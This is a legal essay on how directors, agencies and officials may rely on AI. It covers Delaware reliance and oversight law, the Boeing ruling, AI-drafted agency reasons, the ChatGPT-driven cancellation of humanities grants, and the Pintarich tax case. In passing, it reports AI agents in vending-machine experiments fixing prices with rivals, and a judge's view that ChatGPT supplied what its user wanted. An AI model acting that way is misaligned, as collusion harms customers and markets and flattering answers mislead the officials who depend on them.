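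An AI system fails at the first step because it is not an officer, employee, committee or other person. A director might argue that its output counts as a company record. That argument could work for a table of last year's sales, but not for a forecast of a rival's 2030 earnings, because a forecast does not record something that has already happened.

The system may do better on competence, since tests might show that it values companies more accurately than most bankers do. But Mojica points out that AI has no professional credentials, cannot give sworn assurances and cannot suffer sanctions for misconduct. A banker who signs a careless opinion risks a lawsuit and a ruined reputation, which gives directors a reason to trust the opinion even when they cannot check it. A company could still select a system with reasonable care by comparing several on past deals, so this requirement is the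 easiest to meet.

Directors are safer relying on a person than directly on an AI. The firm Outside General Counsel, writing on Mondaq, advises that a board must rely on the people who use and validate the AI. If the chief financial officer checks an AI analysis and presents it as her own work, the directors are relying on her. In *Van Gorkom*, however, the court refused to treat Van Gorkom's talk as a report under section 141(e), because he was describing an agreement he had not read. It said a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". An officer who forwards an AI analysis without reading it probably gives the board no more protection than Van Gorkom did.

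The law is less clear when an outside expert relies on AI. Mojica reports that every case under the section so far has involved information that people gathered and produced. A court could reasonably ask whether the expert had checked the output well enough to vouch for it. California's statute also lists the people directors may rely on, and JD Supra raises the same question about AI under that statute.

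Directors who fall outside section 141(e) are not automatically liable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) explains that the section matters less often than one might expect, because the business judgment rule, exculpation clauses and insurance usually protect directors anyway. A board that uses AI directly loses one of several defences.

### Caremark and the Boeing ruling

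Directors never vote on most of what a company does, but *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals, established that they must still oversee it. They can be liable if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of a food company whose board had no system for monitoring food safety.

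Delaware treats these failures as disloyalty, so exculpation clauses do not cover them. But shareholders must prove bad faith, a form of scienter, which means showing that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge who decided *Caremark*, who called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

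The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) shows how difficult this is. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and shareholders sued the directors. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), that suit survived because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and required it to create a safety committee. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and pension funds that owned Boeing shares sued again.

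By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The pension funds tried to use the resulting reports against the directors, listing 95 pages of alleged warnings. In August 2026 Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the claims before trial. A warning counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors, clearly signals that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and resembles the harm that followed. Many of the reports described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce and defective parts from a supplier. Directors have wide discretion to manage such risks, but no discretion to break the law.

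The pension funds also argued that Boeing had set production targets it could not meet safely. Nelles, Traps and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the complaint itself described Boeing adjusting and delaying those targets, which supported the presumption of good faith. Their firm represented Boeing, but the ruling supports their account. The ruling is also sensible policy, since directors who feared that every report would become evidence against them would ask for fewer reports.

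AI creates a different problem, because software may filter the warnings that reach the board. No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). Mojica imagines that Caremark had used software to find illegal payments and that the software caught only 40% of them. The board would have had a reporting system but received no warning about the other 60%.

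Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, accepts this consequence in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appears, and holding them liable anyway would turn *Caremark* into a rule about negligence. But they may receive signs that the monitoring itself is failing, such as a sudden fall in alerts or a regulator's inquiry into something the software missed, and doing nothing about those signs could be bad faith. This approach works well for boards that receive such information, but it also makes a director who never learns the 40% figure safer than one who learns it and does nothing, the same perverse incentive as in the investor example. Shareholders would be better off if boards asked for the error rate of any software that screens for illegal conduct.

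### Software that acts between meetings

Software cannot be a director in Delaware, because the Delaware Code requires every director to be a natural person. The board normally acts by majority vote at a meeting, or without a meeting if every director consents in writing or electronically. A director may give that consent in advance, but it must take effect within 60 days, and the director can withdraw it until it does. This limit on deciding in advance does not apply when a board delegates work to managers, which is how most companies would authorise software to act.

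Suppose an airline's board meets every 60 days. In March it lets managers use an AI agent to buy fuel contracts worth up to $5 million a day. By the May meeting the agent could have committed the airline to $300 million of fuel without any director considering a single purchase. The directors deliberated only in March, so the duty of care requires them to consider the total then, as well as the daily limit. They might cap purchases between meetings at $50 million, decide who is alerted when the agent reaches half that amount, and name someone who can switch it off at any hour. These measures resemble the pre-trade risk controls that stockbrokers must use.

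If fuel prices then fall and the airline has overpaid, the law will probably protect the directors because they took a business risk. If the agent instead starts fixing prices with rival buyers, as some agents did in the vending-machine experiments, the directors would still be protected until a warning reached them, but they would lose that protection if they then left the agent running. The duty of care therefore still works for the decision in March, but the duty of oversight is strained over the next 60 days because it depends on a warning reaching someone before the agent has done most of the damage.

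Some decisions must stay with the board. Delaware's merger statute requires directors to approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it, and *Van Gorkom* held that they must do so in an informed and deliberate manner. A board could not meet that duty by telling an AI agent in March to buy any suitable company that came up for sale before May.

### Ignoring AI and obeying it

Directors may eventually have to explain why they did *not* use AI. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, argue that the duty to be informed is developing into what they call the AI judgment rule. Directors must consider the important information reasonably available to them. As AI makes more information easy to obtain, a board that does not use it will find it harder to claim that it was reasonably informed. German law requires "appropriate information" for business decisions,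 and Helleringer and Möslein doubt that directors can meet this standard without digital tools.

They also limit the rule. Directors may weigh the cost of more information against its value. Predictions help little when there is no relevant past data, as in an unprecedented political crisis, or when people are hard to predict. In hiring executives, for example, about 70% of the variation in later performance remains unexplained. The argument is strongest for tasks such as searching 10,000 contracts for a clause that would let customers leave after a takeover. Even there, a board that had lawyers read a careful sample instead would hardly be grossly negligent today.

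Courts defer to directors' decisions, even bad ones, on the assumption that the directors actually made them. The European Union's AI Act requires risk assessments, technical records and human oversight for high-risk systems. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, fear that companies will meet these requirements on paper while nobody exercises judgement. In their example, a system gradually moves a company's staff out of rural areas. Profits rise and the board is pleased, but when a parliamentary inquiry asks how the system's parameters were set, no director can explain.

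They call this failure to question a system "epistemic abdication" and distinguish it from neglecting the paperwork and from knowingly tolerating a dangerous system. They propose no new duties and would keep the business judgment rule, but only where software supports the directors' judgement instead of replacing it. The two are hard to tell apart in a real meeting. Helleringer and Möslein cite experiments in which people were poor at combining AI advice with their own reasoning and tended to follow it completely, especially on questions that involve many numbers, as a valuation does.

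Matera replies that existing law is adequate. In his view, AI changes how directors prove good faith but not the legal standard. Directors will need minutes that show real discussion, regular reviews of how the software performs, and a named person responsible for it. Mojica disagrees and wants Delaware to legislate, arguing that the law gives no clear way to divide blame among directors, managers, suppliers and designers.

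Matera seems right about the standard. Under *Van Gorkom*, courts already ask whether directors found out where a number came from, and they can ask this whether the number came from a model or a chief executive. His confidence in records seems less justified. Boards already use AI to draft agendas and summarise meetings, and the same tools could produce ten thoughtful questions and a page of minutes in seconds. A neat record will therefore prove less than it did when *Van Gorkom* was decided in 1985. Better evidence would be a price that changed after a director objected, or a vote that the board postponed until someone had answered a question.

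Delaware could usefully amend section 141(e) to protect reliance on an AI analysis only if a named person has checked the analysis and presents it to the board. Adding AI to the list of protected sources without this condition would be worse, because directors could then rely on a valuation that nobody had taken responsibility for. Companies can adopt other reforms themselves. Montagnani and Passador suggest board committees for AI and a duty on directors to disclose any stake in the systems the company uses. *Board Oversight of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) encourages companies to appoint directors who know about AI, if they can find candidates who would also do the rest of the job well.

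### An analysis that arrives an hour before the vote

Suppose a company that makes garden tools wants to buy a rival for $380 million. An hour before the vote, the directors receive a 60-page analysis written by an AI system. The analysis values the rival at $400 million. It assumes that the rival will produce $24 million in cash next year, that this will grow by 4% a year indefinitely, and that investors want a 10% return. A standard formula divides next year's cash by the difference between the return and the growth rate, and $24 million divided by 6% is $400 million.

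If growth is only 2%, the same formula gives $300 million, and the company would be overpaying by $80 million. A director doesn't need to understand machine learning to discover this. She needs to ask which assumption matters most, much as someone should have asked Romans why $55 was at the beginning of his range. The board should ask at least these questions:

- Who gave the system its instructions, and which documents did it read?
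- Has anyone checked the figures against the rival's accounts, and will that person vouch for them?
- Where does the 4% growth rate come from, and what is the rival worth at 2%?
- What reasons against the purchase did the analysis leave out?
- Does any director or adviser have a financial interest in the system's supplier?
- Why must the board vote today?

The last question may be the most valuable. An hour gives the directors one minute a page and no time for discussion. If the seller has no real deadline, they should postpone the vote for a few days and ask the chief financial officer to test the valuation. If the deadline is real, they could spend the hour on the growth rate and the largest risks, and approve the deal on the condition that the chief financial officer checks the rest before anyone signs.

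The minutes should record when the analysis arrived, which system produced it, who checked it, what the directors asked and what answers they received. The company should keep the version of the analysis the directors saw, along with the instructions given to the system. It should also decide in advance which AI tools directors may use and how long those tools may keep data, as Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* recommends. Otherwise a director short of time might paste the confidential analysis into a public chatbot for a summary.

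Those conversations can end up in court. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (2026), the chief executive of a video-game company used ChatGPT to plan how to avoid a further payment to the sellers of a studio the company had bought. The Delaware court reinstated the studio's dismissed chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's prompts may become evidence, and may not be privileged if they do not involve a lawyer's legal advice. Krafton's chief executive admitted deleting some relevant chats, which the court noted, according to the National Law Review.

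A year later, each director should be able to explain in her own words why the purchase seemed worth $380 million, what could have made it worth less, and why she accepted that risk. She doesn't need to explain how the model works. If she can only cite the analysis's $400 million figure, she is in much the same position as the directors of Trans Union, although an exculpation clause would probably protect her from paying damages.

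### Investment advisers and trustees

Investment advisers and trustees are also fiduciaries, but they usually serve particular people instead of a large body of shareholders. American advisers must base their advice on the client's goals and circumstances. Customers of an automated adviser typically fill in a questionnaire and receive a portfolio within seconds, so the human deliberation happened earlier, when the firm chose the questions and decided which answers led to which investments. In 2017 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal investment regulator, told such firms to consider whether their questions gathered enough information to support suitable advice. A firm that never asks about debts might put someone with an expensive credit-card balance into shares. Trustees have less room for error than directors, because courts generally hold them to ordinary prudence,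 without the presumption of the business judgment rule. Many states let a trustee delegate investment decisions to an agent, provided the trustee chooses the agent carefully, sets the terms and reviews the agent's work. A trustee who uses software should do at least as much, and should update it with changes in the beneficiary's circumstances, since a portfolio that suited a healthy 50-year-old may be wrong once she needs to pay for care.

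## Giving reasons for agency rules and mass decisions drafted with AI

Company directors record their reasons mainly in case shareholders sue. American government agencies must publish theirs whenever they make a rule, and a court can cancel the rule if the reasons are poor. An AI system can now write those reasons in seconds, even if no official has thought about them.

Suppose the Department of Transportation wants to repeal a rule that heavy trailers must carry reflective tape. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), it must first publish the proposal and invite comments from the public. A haulage firm writes that the tape costs $100 a trailer. A rural sheriff writes that drivers on unlit roads hit parked trailers whose lights have failed. The department must consider these comments. If it goes ahead, it must publish a statement that explains its choice and answers the significant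 comments. People harmed by the repeal can then sue.

Judges review the repeal under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), was also about a repeal. The federal road-safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and most of those belts would be easy to detach. The agency concluded that the rule might save few lives and repealed it. The Supreme Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone, an option its explanation never discussed.

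Under the State Farm test, an agency normally loses if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or if it ignored an important aspect of the problem. It also loses if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion. The Department of Transportation would risk losing, for example, if its statement never mentioned trailers with broken lights. But judges do not ask whether they would have made the same choice, and they defer most when an agency makes technical predictions.

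Courts also disregard reasons that an agency thinks of after making its decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission's order relied on older court decisions, but the Supreme Court found that they did not support it. The Commission's lawyers also pointed to its experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to uphold the order for a reason that the order did not give. The Commission later reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

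### The stockyard cases

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary of Agriculture had capped the fees that livestock traders could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, and the traders complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. Under the ruling, assistants could collect and summarise the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it before deciding.

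When the dispute returned to court, the traders' lawyers questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said he should not have been questioned about this. Nobody may question judges about how they reached a decision, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect. An official must consider the record, but people who doubt that he did usually cannot question him about it. Later cases allow such questions only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

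This arrangement worked fairly well while explanations were hard to write. A long statement that dealt with the sheriff's point was decent evidence that somebody at the department had thought about broken lights. A language model can produce a courteous paragraph that acknowledges the sheriff's concern and rejects it, along with similar paragraphs for 5,000 other comments. The statement would then cover every important aspect of the problem, as *State Farm* requires, and the department would publish it with the repeal, as *Chenery* requires. Because of the 1941 ruling, the sheriff normally could not find out whether any official had read his comment, so an official could ignore the duty to consider it and still win in court.

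If the paragraph cites a crash study that does not exist, the sheriff's lawyers can show this from public documents, however fluent the writing is. Their case is much weaker when they dispute a judgement, such as whether cheaper haulage is worth 30 extra collisions a year, because a court expects little more than a plausible paragraph on such a question and only the department knows whether a person made the judgement.

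### Twelve minutes for a repeal

Some officials want AI to do most of the work of repealing and replacing regulations. In the summer of 2025, the Washington Post obtained a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body within the Executive Office of the President, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, report that the plan was supposed to save 93% of the working hours. It allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. That August, Wired reported that DOGE staff at the housing department were developing SweetREX, a tool to find regulations that no statute requires and speed up their replacement.

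The flood of repeals had not arrived when Ascher and Lewis wrote, and DOGE's former general counsel has said that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work. But senior officials at the Department of Transportation reportedly plan to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". A quick first draft is harmless if staff then spend weeks checking the evidence and rewriting the draft. The danger is that officials will settle on the draft's policy before anyone has considered the alternatives.

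The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans to sort and categorise comments with AI under human supervision, which is more modest and easier to defend. If 4,000 of the 5,000 comments on trailer tape are copies of one letter, software can group them and leave staff more time to read the sheriff's comment. But it could also file his comment under "general opposition", where nobody would notice the point about broken lights. A federal appeals court has warned that officials who rely on severely skewed staff summaries may breach their duty to consider comments, and the same reasoning should apply to AI summaries.

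### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A ruling from New York shows in unusual detail how officials used AI in a mass decision. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, held that the government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Congress created the endowment in 1965 to support work in subjects such as history and literature. Experts and staff assess each application, a council of private citizens gives advice, and the chairperson decides. A senior official with about two decades at the endowment could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, where recipients had broken the terms.

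In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. The endowment's staff rated the DEI connection of every grant made since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or none. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox began looking for reasons to cancel the grants that staff had rated as unconnected with DEI.

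Fox pasted each grant's short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications. Fox copied the explanations into the lists of grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale".

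ChatGPT answered yes to Fox's question for a project to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because it celebrated Dutch colonial culture, and for one to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, because they were valuable cultural heritage. It answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans but no for a programme on war literature for veterans in West Texas. McMahon wrote that the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many rationales suggested that ChatGPT had supplied what its user seemed to want. That is McMahon's guess about the software, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. Fox's question itself explains much of the result, since almost any humanities project relates at least slightly to somebody's culture or identity.

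The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list without being told that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that cancelling a grant was unjustified if its rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. DOGE had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, and the government could not name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

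The notices did not include the rationales. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the endowment was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. A scholar who received it could not have known that a chatbot had linked her project to DEI, or why.

The plaintiffs found out because an agency defending a decision must give the court everything its decision-makers considered. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which explained how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to produce the rest and allowed the plaintiffs to gather further evidence. She relied partly on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including some that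 described the use of ChatGPT. Courts can therefore sometimes examine how officials reached a decision despite the 1941 Morgan ruling, but the plaintiffs needed months of litigation to get that evidence.

### What the judge decided about AI

McMahon gave three grounds for her decision. First, Congress had given DOGE no authority over the endowment's grants. Second, cancelling grants because of the views they seemed to express, or their association with the Biden administration, violated freedom of speech. Third, using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose which grants to cancel violated the constitutional right to equal protection.

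McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, as the plaintiffs had originally argued. When she temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025, she said that a claim under the APA would probably succeed, but only to the extent that it rested on the free speech violation. Supreme Court emergency orders that year cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear APA claims about cancelled grants. Those claims may belong in a specialist court that hears money claims against the government. The plaintiffs' final motions did not rely on the APA, and McMahon left the issue until the Supreme Court resolves it.

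The ruling therefore leaves open how carefully an official must check AI output and whether a chatbot's sentence can count as an agency's reason, but it does settle that the government is responsible for the output it adopts. Government lawyers suggested that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the answers were the government's own. She was clearly right, since otherwise an agency could avoid constitutional limits by using software to make its decisions.

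McMahon's treatment of McDonald may matter more for future cases about deliberation. He testified that he made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. McMahon took this as a sign that he had no meaningful control, and she held that his signature did not turn DOGE's decision into the endowment's. She also had his email conceding the decision to Fox, which few agency heads would write. Without such an email, a court would find it harder to tell an official who never decided from one who decided and forgot the details.

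McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) adds that the government may not give the money to anyone else. The ruling does not bind other judges because it is a trial court decision.

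### Better tools and the right official

Coglianese argues in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* that nothing in administrative law inherently forbids the official whom Congress put in charge from using a well-tested AI tool, even for policy decisions. The agency would have to show that the tool does what it should. If tests proved that it outperformed people, a deliberate refusal to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

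But this kind of testing requires a task that the tool performs many times. The EPA sets a single national limit for ozone, currently 70 parts per billion. Coglianese found that ChatGPT would confidently recommend 60, but with only one limit to set, nobody can check how often such a recommendation is correct. To adopt a limit of 60, the EPA would have to review the health evidence, compare alternatives and forecast their effects, much as it does now.

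Coglianese also describes how DOGE staff asked a language model which contracts at the veterans' health service did not directly support patient care. The contracts it picked for cancellation included some for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code said after leaving the government, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, raises doubts even about well-tested tools. It describes three hypothetical rules based on models that learn from data. In one, a model identifies companies that lend out securities for short periods as especially likely to break the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. Staff confirm this from past cases and require those companies to disclose more. The agency can still meet its duty to give reasons, because people understood the pattern and can defend the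 rule without mentioning the model.

In another example, a model at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) predicts that swallowed drugs with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients will harm children. Nobody knows why, and past data cannot confirm the prediction, but the model has done well in tests, so the FDA requires extra testing of such drugs. The agency could tell a court how it built and tested the model, which would probably be enough, according to the note. But this would explain only why the FDA trusts the model, and the drug's manufacturer wants to know what is wrong with the drug. If a statute required the FDA to weigh three factors, the agency could supply data on all three without knowing whether the model gave 99.99% of the weight to two of them.

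Older models were easier to review. In 2011 a federal court examined a forecast of beluga whale numbers in an Alaskan inlet. The forecast used variables such as growth rates and deaths from killer whales, and a judge who knew no statistics could still ask whether those assumptions were sensible. The FDA's model strains the duty to give reasons, because the court would have to accept test results in place of an explanation. That seems reasonable when the agency is demanding more testing, which will show whether the model was right, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

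Ascher and Lewis, who work for the policy group Governing for Impact, are stricter about rules that AI both chooses and justifies. The APA requires agencies to act after "consideration of the relevant matter presented", which they read as requiring substantive human involvement. They also cite a rule that disqualifies officials with an "unalterably closed mind". Even an opinionated official might change her mind after reading the sheriff's comment. A model instructed to rebut every objection to the repeal may be unable to change course unless someone changes the instructions. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and know of no case in which anyone has met the closed-mind standard.

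Much of the disagreement is about what it means to consider a comment. It could mean giving an accurate and relevant answer, which a well-tested system could do, or being willing to change the decision, which requires the participation of someone with the power to change it. The second reading better explains why agencies ask for comments, since the sheriff wrote to keep the tape on trailers and a refusal, however well written, would be of little use.

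In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem worries that hidden factors may influence a model's output. Commercial models are trained on online text, including racist posts, so an agency that relies on one might be relying on factors Congress never intended it to consider. Courts have the same difficulty with officials' hidden motives and deal with it by policing procedures. Salem doubts that courts should be as tolerant of AI, because the government has to employ people but doesn't have to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower laws protect those who speak out.

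The point about whistleblowers is strong, because a junior lawyer who thinks the repeal is a pretext can say so. The point about training data goes too far if it means that all of the data affects every answer. A clerk who has read racist posts has not necessarily relied on race. The agency needs to know whether the model's answers change with the race of the people involved, and it can test this.

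### Prompts, officials and contracts

Ascher and Lewis think an agency that uses a language model to make a rule must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it trusts the results. Courts already demand similar explanations of mathematical models. Under such a duty, the humanities scholars could have read Fox's prompt, which revealed the test he was applying, in April 2025 instead of waiting for a lawsuit to uncover it.

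Disclosure would help less with the trailer repeal if an official exchanged 300 messages with a model over a month. Agencies can usually keep internal drafts confidential so that staff feel free to disagree, and they would want the same protection for these messages. An official who expected publication could develop her arguments in a private account and then type a neutral prompt for the record. A workable rule would require disclosure of prompts that select, rank or summarise material for a decision, but not of prompts that only improve the wording. The department would then have to publish its instructions for sorting comments, and it could let the sheriff see how the software had classified his comment.

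Another reform would require that a named official be able to defend the reasoning. McDonald's name was on the notices, so a name alone is not a safeguard. A signed statement that the official considered every issue would add little, because a model could write that too. Congress could instead require the official to answer questions at a public meeting before a major rule becomes final. The sheriff, for example, might ask how many parked trailers have broken lights and why the department thinks that number is acceptable. The questioning would be part of the rulemaking, so no court would have to probe the official's mind afterwards.

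An official could prepare for the meeting by memorising AI-written answers, but she would at least know the reasons for her own rule. Public questioning also favours confident speakers, so the transcript should count as evidence without deciding the case by itself. An agency could hold such meetings for a few dozen major rules a year but not for half of all federal regulations in a few months, which would be a useful limit.

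To address Salem's concern about hidden factors, agencies could insist on a right to inspect the AI they buy. Commercial licences often keep a model's design and training data secret, and a federal audit cited in The Regulatory Review found that more than half of the agencies it examined mainly buy generative AI instead of developing it. But even engineers with full access often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer, and inspection would not have saved the humanities grants, which were lost because of a bad question and a lack of review.

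A more useful contract term would make the supplier keep the exact version of the model available for as long as anyone can sue. Experts could then rerun the model with one detail changed. If they removed the words "Chinese American" from the description of the veterans' project and the answer consistently changed from yes to no, that would be strong evidence that the answer had depended on ethnicity.

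*Machine Rulemaking* favours doing more of the scrutiny after a rule takes effect, because careful testing still misses faults. Amazon tried to build a model to choose the best job applicants, but found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The company tried to correct the bias and abandoned the project after four years. Later checks would suit the note's third example, in which the Social Security Administration lets a model approve the strongest disability claims and delay the weakest. The agency could pick 500 delayed claims at random, have staff decide them immediately, and change the model if many turned out to be valid. Later checks are a poor substitute for considering the sheriff's comment, because the department would discover its mistake only after collisions had happened.

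## Deciding an individual's case as a public official

Most people deal with government through decisions about their own taxes, benefits or visas rather than through new regulations. Suppose a Ghanaian engineer applies to stay in Britain with her British husband. The immigration rules require a caseworker at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to decide whether the marriage is genuine. Software has already rated the couple high risk and recommended refusal. The caseworker can accept the recommendation in five seconds or spend 20 minutes reading the couple's messages, bank statements and tenancy agreement.

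A refusal letter would look the same whether or not an official had actually made the decision. To determine whether the refusal is lawful, British and Australian judges ask, among other things, whether someone with the power to decide did so and whether that person knew enough to make the decision. They have no single test like America's arbitrary-and-capricious review.

### A letter that nobody had read

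In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, which he blamed on a long divorce. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest.

The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. He and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December but understood their agreement differently. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

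Celantano typed some details into a system that held hundreds of template letters. The system produced a letter and sent it from another location without him reading it first. In the letter, dated 8 December, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. This was about A$318,000 less than the November total. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on the last day allowed.

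In February Celantano told the accountant that the office was still considering whether to waive the interest. In May the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another A$344,604.90. It later called the December letter an error, and in 2016 it agreed to waive part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again to make a decision that was worse for him.

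All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that A$839,115.43 would settle the whole debt. But two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. Such a decision required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He didn't think he was allowed to waive it, because an internal policy limited officers at his level to waiving A$75,000, although in law he had authority to waive all of it.

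The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters. They expected such cases to be rare, and pointed out that an agency would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect anyone's conclusion. In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal (Huggins, 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*).

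### Justice Kerr's dissent

The third judge, Justice Kerr, would have held the tax office to its letter. He asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had been doing his job. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking, which the official could not then disown. Similarly, a court order that fails to express what the judge meant is still an order until somebody corrects it.

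Kerr also thought the majority had misused an older case. They took their test from a dispute about a refugee tribunal, where the tribunal member had made up his mind and the only question was when his decision became final. The judge in that case had described what decisions usually involve, and Kerr warned that this description may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as computers take over more of the work.

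The majority's test gives a perverse result. If Celantano had thought about the interest for a minute and carelessly agreed to waive it, Pintarich would have had a decision to rely on. He had none because nobody had thought about it. The less attention officials give their letters, the less recipients can rely on them, yet neither a recipient nor a third party such as Pintarich's bank can tell from a letter how much attention it got.

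Three days after the letter, the tax office issued a routine statement showing a debt of A$1,166,902, which counts in its favour. But someone with a letter that named a payout figure could reasonably have assumed that the statement was out of date.

Kerr recognised that a letter can count as a decision and still be legally invalid, for example because the official misunderstood the law. Australian courts sometimes let agencies remake invalid decisions, so his approach would not necessarily leave the government bearing the cost if a faulty program waived interest for 10,000 people overnight. The tax office chose not to argue that its letter was invalid. An agency that wants to avoid being bound by its own letter should have to identify a legal error, which is a fairer burden than proving that its staff were not paying attention.

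Pintarich might have done better under the private-law rules for contracts, which depend on what a message reasonably appears to mean. During the hearing, the judges raised the possibility of a contract, or of *estoppel*, a rule that can stop people from going back on a statement others have relied on. Pintarich asked to add both arguments, but the court refused because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at the trial.

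Under the majority's test, if the caseworker clicked through in five seconds, the engineer in Leeds could argue that nobody had decided her application and that the Home Office still owed her a decision. But she would need evidence of what the caseworker was thinking, and British courts do not have to follow *Pintarich*. *Struggling to Combat the Code* (Sinclair, 2025) lists whether administrative decisions require human cognition among the new questions that automation raises.

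### Acting in the minister's name

British statutes often give powers to a minister, who could not personally judge every marriage. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that a civil servant's decision is the minister's own. The minister still answers to Parliament, including for assigning important work to someone too junior to do it competently. The caseworker can therefore refuse the engineer's application in the Home Secretary's name.

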